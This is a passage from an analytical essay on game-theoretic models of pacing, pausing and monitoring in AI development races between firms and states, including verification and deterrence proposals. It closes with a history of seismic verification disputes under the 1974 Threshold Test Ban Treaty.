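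These levels of trust are very low because the example is so dangerous, and firms need more trust when the danger is lower. If the hazard rate were 0.6 instead of 1, the trust that firms facing an average delay of 3 need before they stop together would rise from 7.5 percent to 38 percent.

The whole analysis depends on the assumption that stopping is permanent. Fudenberg and Koh point out that if firms could restart, the ceiling would no longer hold. The threat to resume could keep a race going past the ceiling, or could support an agreement to stop well before it.

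### Choosing a speed

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* lets firms slow down, pause and speed up again, which is closer to the pacing that Amodei called for in September 2026. The safety threshold described earlier advances at a rate g, between 0 and 1, and there is no risk while the frontier is at or below it. Pacing means moving along the threshold at speed g, and racing means moving at the top speed, 1.

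A firm with capability A, whose rival has capability B, earns profit at the rate

e^(αA − βB).

The parameter α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. In the model, α is larger than β, so both firms earn more when both advance. Development has no direct cost.

The hazard rate may rise as the frontier moves further from the safety threshold. To compare cases, the paper uses the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard rate that would make a race starting at the threshold worth the same to a firm. I will write λ for the effective hazard. If the hazard rate is constant, λ equals it.

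Both cutoffs come from the same calculation. A profit that starts at 1 and grows at rate x is worth 1/(r − x) to a firm that discounts the future at rate r. A constant hazard rate has the same effect as a higher discount rate.

If both firms pace, profits grow at g(α − β) without risk, so pacing is worth

1 / (r − g(α − β)).

If both race, profits grow at α − β, but the hazard applies, so racing is worth

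1 / (r − (α − β) + λ).

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when λ is at least **(1 − g)(α − β)**, which is the lower cutoff.

The upper cutoff comes from the choice facing a firm that is ahead and at the safety threshold while its rival races to catch up. If the leader races too, it gets the racing value above. If it keeps to the threshold, its profit grows at only gα − β, but there is no risk while it stays ahead. Keeping to the threshold is worth 1/(r + β − gα) for as long as the lead lasts. Racing is better when λ is at most **(1 − g)α**.

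Under both cutoffs, a firm should slow down if the risk it avoids is greater than the profit growth it loses. A firm that slows from speed 1 to speed g loses growth of (1 − g)α. If its rival slows as well, it gets (1 − g)β of that back, because the rival takes less business from it.

### Below, between and above the cutoffs

With α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 1/2, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. With a constant hazard rate of 0.9 above the safety threshold, pacing is worth 1/2.5 = 0.400 and open racing is worth 1/2.9 = 0.345.

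This case lies between the cutoffs, where racing and pacing are both equilibria. Both firms prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about alone. Suppose a firm with a lead of 0.1 slows to the safe pace until its rival draws level, and the rival then keeps racing. The leader's payoff is 0.340, slightly less than the 0.345 it would get by racing throughout. So the leader slows down only if it expects the rival to slow down too once they are level.

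Below the lower cutoff, pacing cannot last, because either firm can secure at least the racing value by racing, whatever the other does, and that value is more than pacing would give it. The LessWrong essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* makes a similar point about a simpler game, in a comment by its author: if the benefit of winning is greater than the harm of losing, then at very low risk both parties prefer racing together to pausing together.

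"Low" here means low relative to the profits at stake. With a hazard rate of 0.4, the two racing firms face a 33 percent chance of catastrophe in each unit of time, yet racing is worth 0.417 to them and pacing only 0.400. In the model, a catastrophe costs a firm only its future profits. According to the paper, pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also counted everyone else's losses.

Above the upper cutoff, pacing is still an equilibrium, but racing in every situation no longer is, because a leader at the safety threshold would gain by slowing down for a while, even against a rival that never slowed down.

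### How long progress can stay hidden

All this assumes that each firm can see the other's progress. In an extension, a new model stays secret for a fixed time L, until the firm deploys it. The model earns profit, creates risk and becomes visible to the rival only once it is deployed.

If both firms are pacing and one secretly begins to race, it gains 1 − g on its rival per unit of time. The rival notices only after a delay of L, when the racer already leads by (1 − g)L. The rival then races permanently. Between the cutoffs, this threat is credible because racing is the best reply to a racer. But both firms are now moving at top speed, so the secret racer keeps its lead until the catastrophe.

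In the worked case, secret racing is worth

B(L) = (1 − e^(−2.4L)) / 2.4 + e^(−2.4L) / 2.9.

The first term covers the period in which the rival is still pacing, and the second covers the race that follows. The formula gives 0.345, the value of open racing, if the rival notices immediately (L = 0), and 1/2.4 = 0.417 if it never notices. Pacing is worth 0.400, so secret racing becomes more valuable than pacing once L passes L* ≈ 0.61, at which point the racer has a lead of about 0.30. A lead of that size makes its profits about 36 percent higher than in a level race.

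The longest tolerable lag depends heavily on the hazard rate. The other rows below come from the same formula with only that figure changed.

| Hazard rate | Value of open racing (pacing is worth 0.400) | Longest lag that supports pacing | Secret racer's lead by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.417 | None | – |
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 0.7 | 0.370 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.357 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
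| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.334 | 1.50 | 0.75 |
| 1 or more | 0.333 or less | Any lag | – |

At a hazard rate of 0.4, pacing fails however good the monitoring is, because the firms would race even if they could see everything. At 1 or above, pacing can be sustained however long the detection lag is. A firm gains no more by racing against a rival that never finds out than by pacing, so the rival doesn't need to threaten it. Whether pacing can be sustained depends on monitoring only between the two cutoffs. In that range, firms can make pacing easier to sustain by revealing their internal progress before deployment, for instance through outside evaluators who work inside the company.

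Faster safety research can substitute for faster detection. With the hazard rate still at 0.9, if safety advanced at 1/4 instead of 1/2, the longest tolerable lag would fall from 0.61 to about 0.08. If safety advanced at 3/4, any lag would be tolerable.

The rival has to notice within 0.61 units of time, a little over half the expected time to catastrophe in an open race, which is 1.1 units here. That comparison holds whatever the unit is. The 0.61 should not be read as a number of years, and neither of two possible conversions to years gives firms that look much like AI companies. If one unit were a year, a discount rate of 3 would mean that the firms valued a dollar of profit next year at 5 cents. If the firms discounted at a more ordinary 10 percent a year, one unit would be 30 years and L* about 18 years, but racing at full speed would then raise a firm's own profit by only about 7 percent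 a year.

### Firms that are not equal

The calculation of L* assumes that the two firms start level. If one is ahead, the paper's pacing equilibrium requires it to give up its lead by waiting at the safety threshold while the other races to catch up. In the worked case, a leader that starts at the threshold will do this only if its lead is below about 0.29. With a larger lead, it prefers to race forever, even though both firms would have paced if they had started level. An agreement may therefore be easiest to reach while the leading developers are close together, before one of them pulls ahead.

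The ceiling in *Racing to Ruin* extends to any number of firms if they can see one another stop, because each can count on the rest to follow. The results on hidden progress cover only two firms. With more, a firm that raced in secret would gain on all the others at once, and every firm would have to resist doing so.

### A hazard that nobody knows

Both firms in these models know the hazard rate and agree on it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* they also know exactly where the safety threshold is, which no AI developer does. Going by the table above, a firm that believed the hazard rate was 0.7 when it was really 0.9 would keep pacing only up to a lag of 0.20, instead of 0.61. If it believed the rate was 0.4, it would race even under perfect monitoring. As in the threshold game, one sceptical firm is enough to break the agreement, and inspectors can do little to change what a firm believes.

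Firms that are unsure of the danger may also try to learn from each other. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that, under safety risk, the advantage of moving first can push firms to deploy AI too early, but firms may also hold back to let a rival experiment first. Holding back would slow a race down, and the models with a known hazard leave out this effect.

It also matters whether the risk comes from deployment or from internal use. In the extension with hidden progress, a secret model is harmless until its owner deploys it, so the rival learns of the breach when the danger begins. If a model can cause a catastrophe while the company is using it internally, the danger begins before the rival knows of the breach. The company racing in secret would share that danger, which gives it some reason to hold back, but the threat of a later race would come too late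 to protect anyone.

*Racing to Ruin* assumes that the danger ends when development does, while the July version considers a technology that stays dangerous after everyone has stopped. A firm then weighs the profit from developing further against the added risk, since it faces the existing risk either way. Fudenberg and Koh find that a severe but constant hazard cannot stop such a race, and that a higher level of risk can prolong it, because firms that may soon lose everything have less to protect.

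### A regulator, and a limit on top speed

Neither paper includes an outside regulator, but the formula for secret racing can be used to estimate roughly how large a fine one would need to impose. At a hazard rate of 0.9, the most a firm could gain by racing in secret is 0.417 − 0.400 = 0.017, about 4 percent of its value under pacing. A fine slightly larger than that, imposed when the advance came to light, would deter the firm however long the lag. At a hazard rate of 0.4, a fine of about 4 percent would be enough only if the regulator detected racing at once. With a very long lag, the fine would have to be about 32 percent. A regulator is therefore most useful when the firms themselves see little danger. Two rival states have no such regulator, though two companies in one country may.

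Even ideal monitoring does not guarantee that the firms will pace. In the model with hidden progress, racing together is an equilibrium at every lag and every hazard rate, including those above the upper cutoff. A firm that is level with a racing rival may as well race too, because the rival sets the frontier and slowing down would not reduce the danger. Monitoring removes the reward for breaking an agreement to pace, but each firm still needs a reason to expect the other to start pacing.

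The models also let a firm go to full speed at any time. If a verified cap on chips lowered the top speed from 1 to 0.75 in the worked case, the upper cutoff would fall from 1 to 0.5. The hazard rate of 0.9 would then be well above the cutoff, so the firms could sustain pacing at any lag. Limiting what a firm can do in secret can therefore make up for slow detection, as long as the parties can check the chips.

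## How much monitoring a pause between two states needs

Two rival states have no regulator to fine them, so a pause between them depends on each state's threat to resume development if the other breaches it. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan works out how much monitoring this threat needs and whether the two states would pay for it.

The model has a leader and a follower that trails it by six months. During the pause, both stop research that makes AI more capable but continue safety research. If the follower secretly resumes, it needs 12 months to catch up with the paused leader, twice its original lag. It moves quickly at first because 81 percent of its initial progress comes from picking up the leader's methods. As the gap closes, it has less left to learn from the leader and must rely on its own, slower research. These 12 months are the leader's response window, w. If the leader learns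 of the breach within that time, it can restart while it is still ahead.

### Four payoffs

Gan assumes that each state values its survival at 1 and control over the outcome of AI development at another 4. The states share control equally if both pause or both develop AI. Developing AI lowers a state's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if only one develops AI and 40 percent if both do.

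| Outcome for a state | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It breaches, and its rival does not respond in time | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both states pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both states race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It keeps pausing while its rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, the two states face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by advancing than by pausing, whether its rival pauses (3.2 rather than 2.5) or advances (1.0 rather than 0.6). Both therefore advance and get 1.0 each, although each would get 2.5 if both paused.

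### Why a one-in-three chance of detection is enough

Monitoring intensity, m, is the average number of findings per month that inspectors would make if a state were in breach. Findings come at random moments, so the chance of at least one within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). If inspectors make a finding within the window, the rival restarts and both states get the racing payoff.

A state that breaches gains 0.7 if nobody finds out in time (3.2 instead of 2.5) and loses 1.5 if somebody does (1.0 instead of 2.5). The gamble stops paying once the chance of timely detection reaches 0.7/2.2, or 32 percent. Gan expresses the same condition through a measure of temptation,

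ln((3.2 − 1.0)/(2.5 − 1.0)) = 0.383,

and the deterrence test is that m must be at least 0.383/w. With a 12-month window, that is 0.032 findings a month. At this rate inspectors would take 31 months on average to find a breach, far longer than the window, yet a state that weighs its chances as the model does would not try one.

A state that tries anyway would probably succeed, because at this level of monitoring 68 percent of breaches go undetected until it is too late. Deterrence protects the leader against a calculating rival, but much less against one that has miscalculated or that wants control more than the leader supposes. To cut the success rate to 10 percent, the states would need 0.19 findings a month, six times as many as at this level.

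They would not agree to that, because each state must gain more from the pause than it loses to monitoring. In the example, the pause is worth 1.5 more to each state than the race, and monitoring reduces that gain by 27 times m. Neither state will therefore accept an m above 1.5/27, or 0.056 findings a month. Enough monitoring to deter breaches at the start of the pause reduces the gain of 1.5 by 0.86, which is more than half. Even if monitoring used up the whole gain, about half of all attempted breaches would still succeed.

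Both tests can be met only if 0.383/w is at most 0.056, which requires a response window of at least 6.9 months. Passing them makes the pause possible but doesn't guarantee it, because both states racing is an equilibrium here too.

The result depends heavily on how dangerous each government thinks AI is. Suppose one government believes all three risks of catastrophe are half as large as the example assumes. By Gan's formulas, it would need to face a 50 percent chance of timely detection, and the pause would be worth only 1.05 more to it than the race. The shortest acceptable window would rise to about 18 months, so the 12-month window would be too short from the first day.

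### The clock

Chips keep accumulating during the pause. Gan assumes that installed compute doubles every six months, and that four times the compute makes research twice as fast. A follower that breaches late therefore does research faster than one that breaches early, while the leader's models have not improved. The late breacher takes less time to catch up, which shortens the response window.

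| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Findings per month needed to deter | Payoff from the pause after paying for monitoring (racing gives 1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The agreement is no longer worth its cost after month 18.9. At month 24, inspectors could still deter a breach, but at a cost of 1.8 to each state, and both would rather race. The gap between the two countries' best models would be the same as on the first day, so comparing them would show no change.

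A fixed standard for inspection fails for the same reason. Suppose the parties agree at the start that inspectors must find any breach within a year. If the follower breaches at month 12 and inspectors find out ten months later, they have met the standard, but the follower overtook the leader more than a month before they found out. The time allowed for finding a breach would have to get shorter as the pause went on.

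In the model, the window shrinks only because compute grows, so it would stop shrinking if the states also froze their stocks of chips. If compute doubled every three months instead of six, the agreement would fail after month 10.9.

### What moves the date

The terms of the agreement and the similarity of the two states both change how long it can last.

| Change to the example | Last month at which the pause can hold |
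|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Both states do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| A race would give the leader 55 percent of control | 10.8 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never possible |

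With cheaper monitoring, the limit is 31.8 months because the pause in the example is planned to last 36 months. After 31.8 months, the leader is due to restart before a secret programme could catch up.

In the example, matched safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe during the pause from 10 percent to 6.8 percent. This makes a breach less attractive and raises the amount each state will pay for monitoring. The benefit remains as long as verifying the safety work adds no more than 27 percent to the cost of monitoring.

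A follower with the leader's compute would catch up in 4.4 months, so deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. At half the baseline cost, an agreement between such rivals could at least begin. Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model had the opposite result because the leader had to give up its lead, whereas in Gan's pause the leader keeps its lead and so has time to respond.

None of these dates is a forecast. Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values given to survival and control. Gan also chose the cost of monitoring for illustration. The model assumes that all findings are true and public, so it leaves out false alarms. Its cost of monitoring covers resources but not the secrets that inspectors might learn. The leader could also breach, and the example sets the follower's window for responding at 12 months. If that window also shrinks as compute grows, the limit may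 move from month 18.9 to month 12.4.

The assumption that matters most may be that a breach succeeds as soon as the follower overtakes the frozen leader. In the full simulation, a follower that breaches on the first day and goes unnoticed for all 36 months does overtake the leader. But it then has nobody to learn from, and the leader, after restarting on schedule, is still the first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field. If success means building that AI first, the follower's breach fails even without monitoring. The finding that the window shrinks is more robust than any of the dates, because it holds in every variant Gan tests that has a window at all.

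### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposes a pause of this kind between the United States and China. The group is a nonprofit known for a 2025 scenario about an uncontrolled race. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported the release of the group's proposal, Plan A, on 9 July 2026. In Plan A, the two governments strike a deal in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of the best human experts, and resume in 2040.

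Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the plan's text, describes how the pause would be enforced. The two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips. They would trace existing chips through customer records and by looking for large data centres, which are easy to see, then move all the chips to licensed sites that the other country's auditors can inspect. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would account for 98.5 percent of existing chips.

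A five-year pause is more than three times as long as Gan's example can support, and more than twice as long as it can support with matched safety research. Plan A also has the two countries raise their capabilities together and makes the resulting models available to everyone, so neither would have much of a lead to lose. Gan treats equals as a separate case, in which a breach has to create a decisive lead. The pause can hold until month 12.4 if such a lead takes as much progress as a full-speed programme makes in its first 12 months, but the pause cannot begin if six months' worth is enough.

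But Gan assumes that the breaching state secretly restarts its normal research programme, while under Plan A auditors would be watching nearly all of its chips. A secret project would have only the missing 1.5 percent, and the AI Futures Project calculates that it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Gan's equations give a similar result. If the hidden project puts the usual half of its compute into research and cannot obtain more chips, it needs about 12 years to make the progress that a full-speed programme with all the country's chips makes in its first year. If its hidden stock doubles every six months, like everyone else's, it needs just over three years, well within the planned pause. For an agreement of this length, keeping new chips away from a hidden project may therefore matter more than finding the last of the old ones.

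This check is not fully independent, because Gan took estimates of the speed of development and the risk of a race from the AI Futures Project's own work. The size of a hidden project is also uncertain. A discussion under *Additional research for Plan A* cites a median estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents before allowing for detection, close to the 1.7 million that OpenAI used at the end of 2025.

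Astral Codex Ten gives further reasons for ending the pause within a decade or two. Agreements between rivals tend to collapse. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic warheads, expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Better chips and algorithms would also eventually let somebody train a dangerous model on a university department's equipment, and inspectors could not watch every such site.

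China's willingness to sign depends partly on being behind the United States, since an enforced tie would improve its position. *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* concedes, in a reply defending the plan, that the argument that China wants a deal would be much weaker if China caught up, though the United States might then want one more.

### When a state would pause anyway

Detection matters less if a state has little to gain from breaking out. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a study of AI chips that can prove how their owners use them, estimate how good a state's chances would have to be before it broke an agreement. They set the value of continued cooperation at 1 and the value of winning a race at U. Losing the race counts as 0, and so does a catastrophe, which happens with probability p. If the first state to breach goes on to win with probability q, the agreement is stable as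 long as

U × (1 − p) × q < 1.

With U at 1.5 and p at 10 percent, the agreement holds if q is below 74 percent. Fast detection would keep q near 50 percent, because the rival could join the race almost at once. The margin shrinks quickly if states value winning more. With U at 2, q has to stay below 56 percent.

A high enough risk of catastrophe makes the agreement stable even if the first state to breach it is certain to win. The paper gives the threshold for this risk as 1/U, but its own inequality implies 1 − 1/U, which is one third when U is 1.5.

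The same calculation applies to the decision to join. Aarne and Petrie suggest that even a state with an 80 percent chance of winning might sign. With their main figures, however, it would narrowly refuse, because racing would be worth 1.08. It would sign if it put the risk of catastrophe above about 17 percent, or if the weaker state offered it better terms.

They also compare agreements that only verify how chips are used with agreements that require chips to block forbidden work. If the chips are only monitored, both states keep a large stock of unrestricted compute. Either can then respond quickly to a breach, but the race that follows would be sudden and dangerous. Chips that enforce the rules prevent most breaches, but a state that got around the restrictions would gain a bigger lead, because its rival's chips would still be restricted.

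In this calculation q is a guess, and it is the only term that depends on the quality of monitoring. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) leaves monitoring out. In its model, a leading state and a lagging state each choose once between pausing and racing. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but if a racing state wins, there is a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Each state's loss from a catastrophe is some multiple of the value of a safe victory. The table applies the paper's formulas to a contest in which the loser gets nothing and a small advantage in capability greatly improves a state's chance of winning.

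| | Low cost of catastrophe | Middle range | High cost of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rivals are level | Below 1.6: both race | 1.6 to 8.9: each does what it expects the other to do | Above 8.9: both pause |
| The leader has an 88 percent chance of winning if both make the same choice | Below 1.4: both race | 1.4 to 3.6: the leader pauses and the laggard races | Above 3.6: both pause |

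When two states are level and the harm from a catastrophe would be in the middle range, neither gains by racing while the other pauses. Inspectors would then only have to reassure each state that the other had stopped, with no need for threats of punishment. Gan's payoffs fit the harder case, where the harm is at the low end and a state would rather race even if it knew its rival was pausing. When one state has a clear lead, monitoring should focus on the laggard, because the leader will pause at levels of harm that would not stop the laggard.

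All these thresholds fall when winning matters less. If the loser of a race kept 30 percent of the value of winning, evenly matched rivals could both pause at a cost of 0.8 instead of 1.6. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are coming to see the cost of losing control as higher, citing expert statements, opinion polls and new safety institutes since 2023. This evidence suggests concern but doesn't measure how governments would weigh a catastrophe against winning.

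### Would the other state really restart?

The threat to resume development deters a rival only if the threatening state would carry it out. In Gan's example it would, because racing is worth 1.0 to it and continuing to wait is worth 0.6. By restarting, the state recovers 1.2 in expected control but loses 0.6 to extra development and 0.2 to added risk to its survival. The example assumes that a race between the two states carries a 40 percent risk of catastrophe. If that risk were above about 53 percent and nothing else changed, the state would do better to let its rival win.

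The AI Futures Project's estimates of the danger lie beyond that point. When Gan puts them into the model, a race from the beginning of the pause carries an 80 percent risk. The leader would not restart at that risk, so no amount of monitoring can deter the follower. After 6.1 months, safety research has made a race survivable enough for the leader's threat to restart to be believable. Time runs out at month 10.4, so the agreement can hold for only about four months.

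Lowering the risk of a race doesn't solve the problem. If a race carries a 28 percent risk, the leader would be willing to resume racing from the first day of the pause, but the pause is worth so little more than racing that the states would stop paying for monitoring almost immediately. If monitoring cost half as much, they would pay for it until month 5.3. The threat to race works best when racing is dangerous enough to be worth avoiding but safe enough to be worth resuming, and in this model that range of risk is narrow.

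Plan A uses a different punishment, partly because it lets both countries build up enormous amounts of compute. Its planners prefer to make progress with more chips instead of better algorithms, since algorithms, unlike chips, leak to secret projects. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* points out that if the deal collapsed, this compute would fuel a much faster race than the one the deal had prevented. If extinction was nearly certain without the deal, a faster race could hardly make things worse. But if the risk was 10 percent and a shortage of compute would have kept progress slow, the deal could greatly increase the danger it was meant to reduce.

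The plan proposes "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction". The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and its chips would stop working without regular coded messages from China. A state that detected a breach could then disable its rival's chips instead of joining a dangerous race. But it would need to be sure of its evidence, and each country would have to give its main adversary the power to shut down much of its economy.

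### Sabotage as a punishment

States might also use sabotage without any agreement. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this "mutual assured AI malfunction". They argue that major powers would disable each other's most threatening projects rather than let a rival build AI that could dominate them. The methods range from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and physical strikes on data centres. They think a moratorium would be unenforceable without such a threat.

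A state that sabotages a rival's project doesn't have to take on the risks of racing, so the threat of sabotage can be credible where a threat to restart is not. But it may also deter less. Suppose that sabotage ended a secret programme and returned both states to Gan's pause. The guilty state would have wasted 0.6 on development and would end up with 1.9, compared with 1.0 after a race. Deterring it would then take a 54 percent chance of timely detection, instead of 32 percent. That would require 0.064 findings a month, more than the two states would pay for even at the start. To deter as well as a race does, sabotage would have to leave the guilty state a further 0.9 worse off.

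Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND similarly object that a state that halts its own programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it may as well continue and risk sabotage. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that a determined state would still have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow it down and reveal its intentions. Its rivals could also aim their threats at the most dangerous methods, especially fully automated AI research, and so push it towards safer ones. These arguments support using sabotage to slow and steer a race, but Gan's agreement needs more than that from a punishment.

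A state must also recognise a breach before it can punish one. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that governments would often misjudge the evidence. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips and attack, when China was only preparing a national cloud service. Or it might count chips and data centres but miss a better algorithm. In January 2025, American officials were surprised when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that had needed far less computing infrastructure than its American rivals. If progress can be sudden, a government that waits for clearer evidence may act too late. Each side knows the other faces this risk, so both have a reason to strike first.

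Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race for superintelligence dangerous, whether or not states adopt their proposals. They add that a red line need not be exact. American generals have said that a destructive enough cyberattack could lead to a nuclear response, and no rival has tested where that line is. Hendrycks and Khoja expect automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They also recommend inspections and regular talks to make the red lines clearer.

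The comparison with cyberattacks is limited because a collapsed power grid is obvious to everyone, whereas a laboratory can hand its research over to AI gradually and out of sight. A vague limit can make a cautious state stay well within it, but it doesn't help the other state decide whether a particular data centre has broken it. The harm from a mistaken accusation also depends on the punishment. A state that resumes its own research in response to a breach that never happened gives up the benefits of the pause, while one that bombs a data centre may start a war.

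*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) warns that if developers protected their projects well enough to stop cyberattacks and covert methods, rivals could sabotage them only with missiles, and deterrence would be dangerously unstable. For this reason Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening their projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. They also rely on leading data centres being too large and too hot to put underground. But a small secret project may avoid both problems, and rivals would have to find it before they could threaten it.

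## The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests

In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to test nuclear weapons underground with a yield above 150 kilotons, the explosive force of 150,000 tons of TNT. The United States struggled for years to decide whether the Soviet Union was breaching the limit, because American estimates of the yield of Soviet explosions could be off by a factor of two.

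### A number left blank

In *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007), a participant recalls that the negotiations took about three weeks. The negotiators left the limit blank in the printed treaty, and Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev set it in Moscow. Soviet ministries had wanted to be allowed one or two explosions of more than a megaton, three or four of 500 kilotons, and a descending series of smaller ones.

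*Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists, explains that both countries had conducted many tests above 150 kilotons in the 1960s, and that the cap limited the explosive force of new warheads. But the cap did not mark a danger threshold, since a weapon designer presumably learns little more from a 151-kiloton test than from a 149-kiloton one.

Both governments announced in 1976 that they would keep to the limit, but the US Senate did not approve the treaty until 1990. One reason for the delay was doubt about whether anyone could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough.

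### Estimating yield from seismic waves

An underground explosion sends pressure waves through the Earth, and distant seismometers record them. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, sets out how analysts turned those recordings into kilotons. They began by calculating a magnitude,

m = log(A/T) + B,

where A is the size of the ground movement, T is the duration of one wave cycle and B corrects for distance. They then found the yield, Y, from a formula of the form

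m = a + b log Y + bias correction,

with a and b fitted to explosions whose yields they already knew.

Detecting the tests was easy. A group of seismometers in Norway clearly recorded a Soviet explosion of a quarter of a kiloton from 3,800 kilometres away. A country could muffle a small test by setting it off in a large underground cavity, but the study found no credible way to hide one above 10 kilotons. Tests far below the 150-kiloton limit could therefore be detected, and the two governments argued only about how large the explosions were.

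The known yields came mostly from Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of an explosion's energy. The main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, sits on old, cold rock that transmits pressure waves strongly. For explosions of the same size, the waves from Kazakhstan were about twice as large, so an analyst who applied the Nevada formula without a correction would greatly overestimate Soviet yields. The American government increased its correction several times as evidence accumulated.

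Even with the right correction, individual measurements varied. The government described its method as accurate to a factor of two, meaning the true yield would lie between half and double the estimate 95 percent of the time. For a test measured at 150 kilotons, that is a range of 75 to 300 kilotons.

In 1987 a Defense Department official told senators that such a test might, "with 95 percent probability", have been as large as 300 kilotons. The Office of Technology Assessment called this misleading. The chance that a 300-kiloton test would measure 150 or less is below 1 in 40, and the chance that three in a row would do so is about 1 in 64,000. A cheat can't control the direction of a random error, so each further test adds to the risk of exposure. A consistent error is more useful to a cheat, but only if it makes the tests look smaller and the cheat knows it. The uncorrected Nevada formula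 made the tests look larger.

### The charge of a likely violation

In March 1987 the Reagan administration reported to Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty. Depending on the method used to estimate yield, about 10 of the more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 could have had best estimates above 150 kilotons. When analysts applied the same method to American tests, about as many came out above the limit.

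If both countries complied with the limit but tested right up to it, about half of their 150-kiloton tests would still measure above it. With a factor-of-two error in the measurements, there is a 92 percent chance that at least one of 20 such tests will measure 225 kilotons or more. One set of calculations, corrected for geology, put the six largest Soviet tests in Kazakhstan between 1976 and 1986 at an average of 149.7 kilotons.

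The accusers also pointed out that the largest explosions in Kazakhstan grew markedly about two years after the treaty. The Soviet Union might have been cheating, or it might have moved its large tests there from its Arctic site. Statistical studies of the whole series of tests found it consistent with a 150-kiloton limit. Evernden and Marsh also called the claims of cheating incorrect in *Physics Today*.

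### Breaches that do not matter

The negotiators had expected some tests to exceed the limit by accident, because designers cannot predict a weapon's yield exactly. The two governments therefore agreed that "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year" would not count as violations. Either side could ask for consultations about them, and the United States said it would review each one to make sure it was not part of a wider attempt to exceed the limit.

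The Office of Technology Assessment compares the 150-kiloton limit with a speed limit of 55 miles per hour. Police do not stop a driver measured at 58.7, because neither the speedometer nor the radar is that accurate, but they do stop one measured at over 65. By that standard, an explosion would have to measure about 180 to 190 kilotons before anyone concluded that a violation was likely. A government could exploit this tolerance once or twice and claim it was an accident, so the Office advises setting a limit at a level where slightly larger tests would not be especially valuable.

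American officials had a more general standard for how much undetected cheating was acceptable. Paul Nitze, an adviser to President Reagan on arms control, told senators in 1988 that verification was effective if the United States would detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit. Under this standard, inspectors can miss small breaches and, as in Gan's model, can find a serious one late, as long as there is still time to respond effectively.

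How precise the instruments must be depends on how much a country could gain from a breach. A factor-of-two error spans 50 to 200 kilotons around a 100-kiloton limit, but only 0.5 to 2 kilotons around a 1-kiloton limit. The same relative error may therefore matter less under a stricter treaty.

American officials tightened their standard over time. In 1974 they accepted an error factor of about 2.5, as later defined. In the 1980s they asked for 1.3, and many observers suspected that they chose this figure because a new measuring system they favoured could achieve it. A government that dislikes a treaty can keep asking for more certainty unless the parties have agreed beforehand how large a breach must be to do harm.

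### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose inspectors carry out 1,000 checks and the party is cheating in 5 percent of them. Their test flags 80 percent of the cases of cheating, but also 10 percent of the honest cases. It will therefore flag 40 of the 50 cases of cheating and 95 of the 950 honest ones. Only 40 of the 135 flagged cases, about 30 percent, involve cheating.

The result depends on how common cheating is. If half of the parties cheated, about 89 percent of those flagged by the same test would be cheaters. Two officials can therefore reasonably disagree about the same reading if only one of them already distrusts the other country. The test ban dispute was a disagreement of this kind, since seismic evidence alone could not show what the Soviet government was likely to attempt.

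The next table applies this reasoning to the treaty. It assumes that 1 test in 20 breaks the limit with a yield of 225 kilotons, that the rest are exactly 150, and that analysts flag any reading above 190. The percentages are calculated from the error factors in the Office of Technology Assessment study.

| Error factor | Honest tests flagged | Breaches flagged | Flagged tests that are breaches |
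|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 68% | 12% |
| 1.5 | 13% | 79% | 25% |
| 1.3 | 4% | 90% | 55% |

Better instruments mainly reduce false accusations against parties that comply. Reducing measurement uncertainty from a factor of 2 to a factor of 1.3 catches about a third more breaches and cuts false alarms by more than four fifths.

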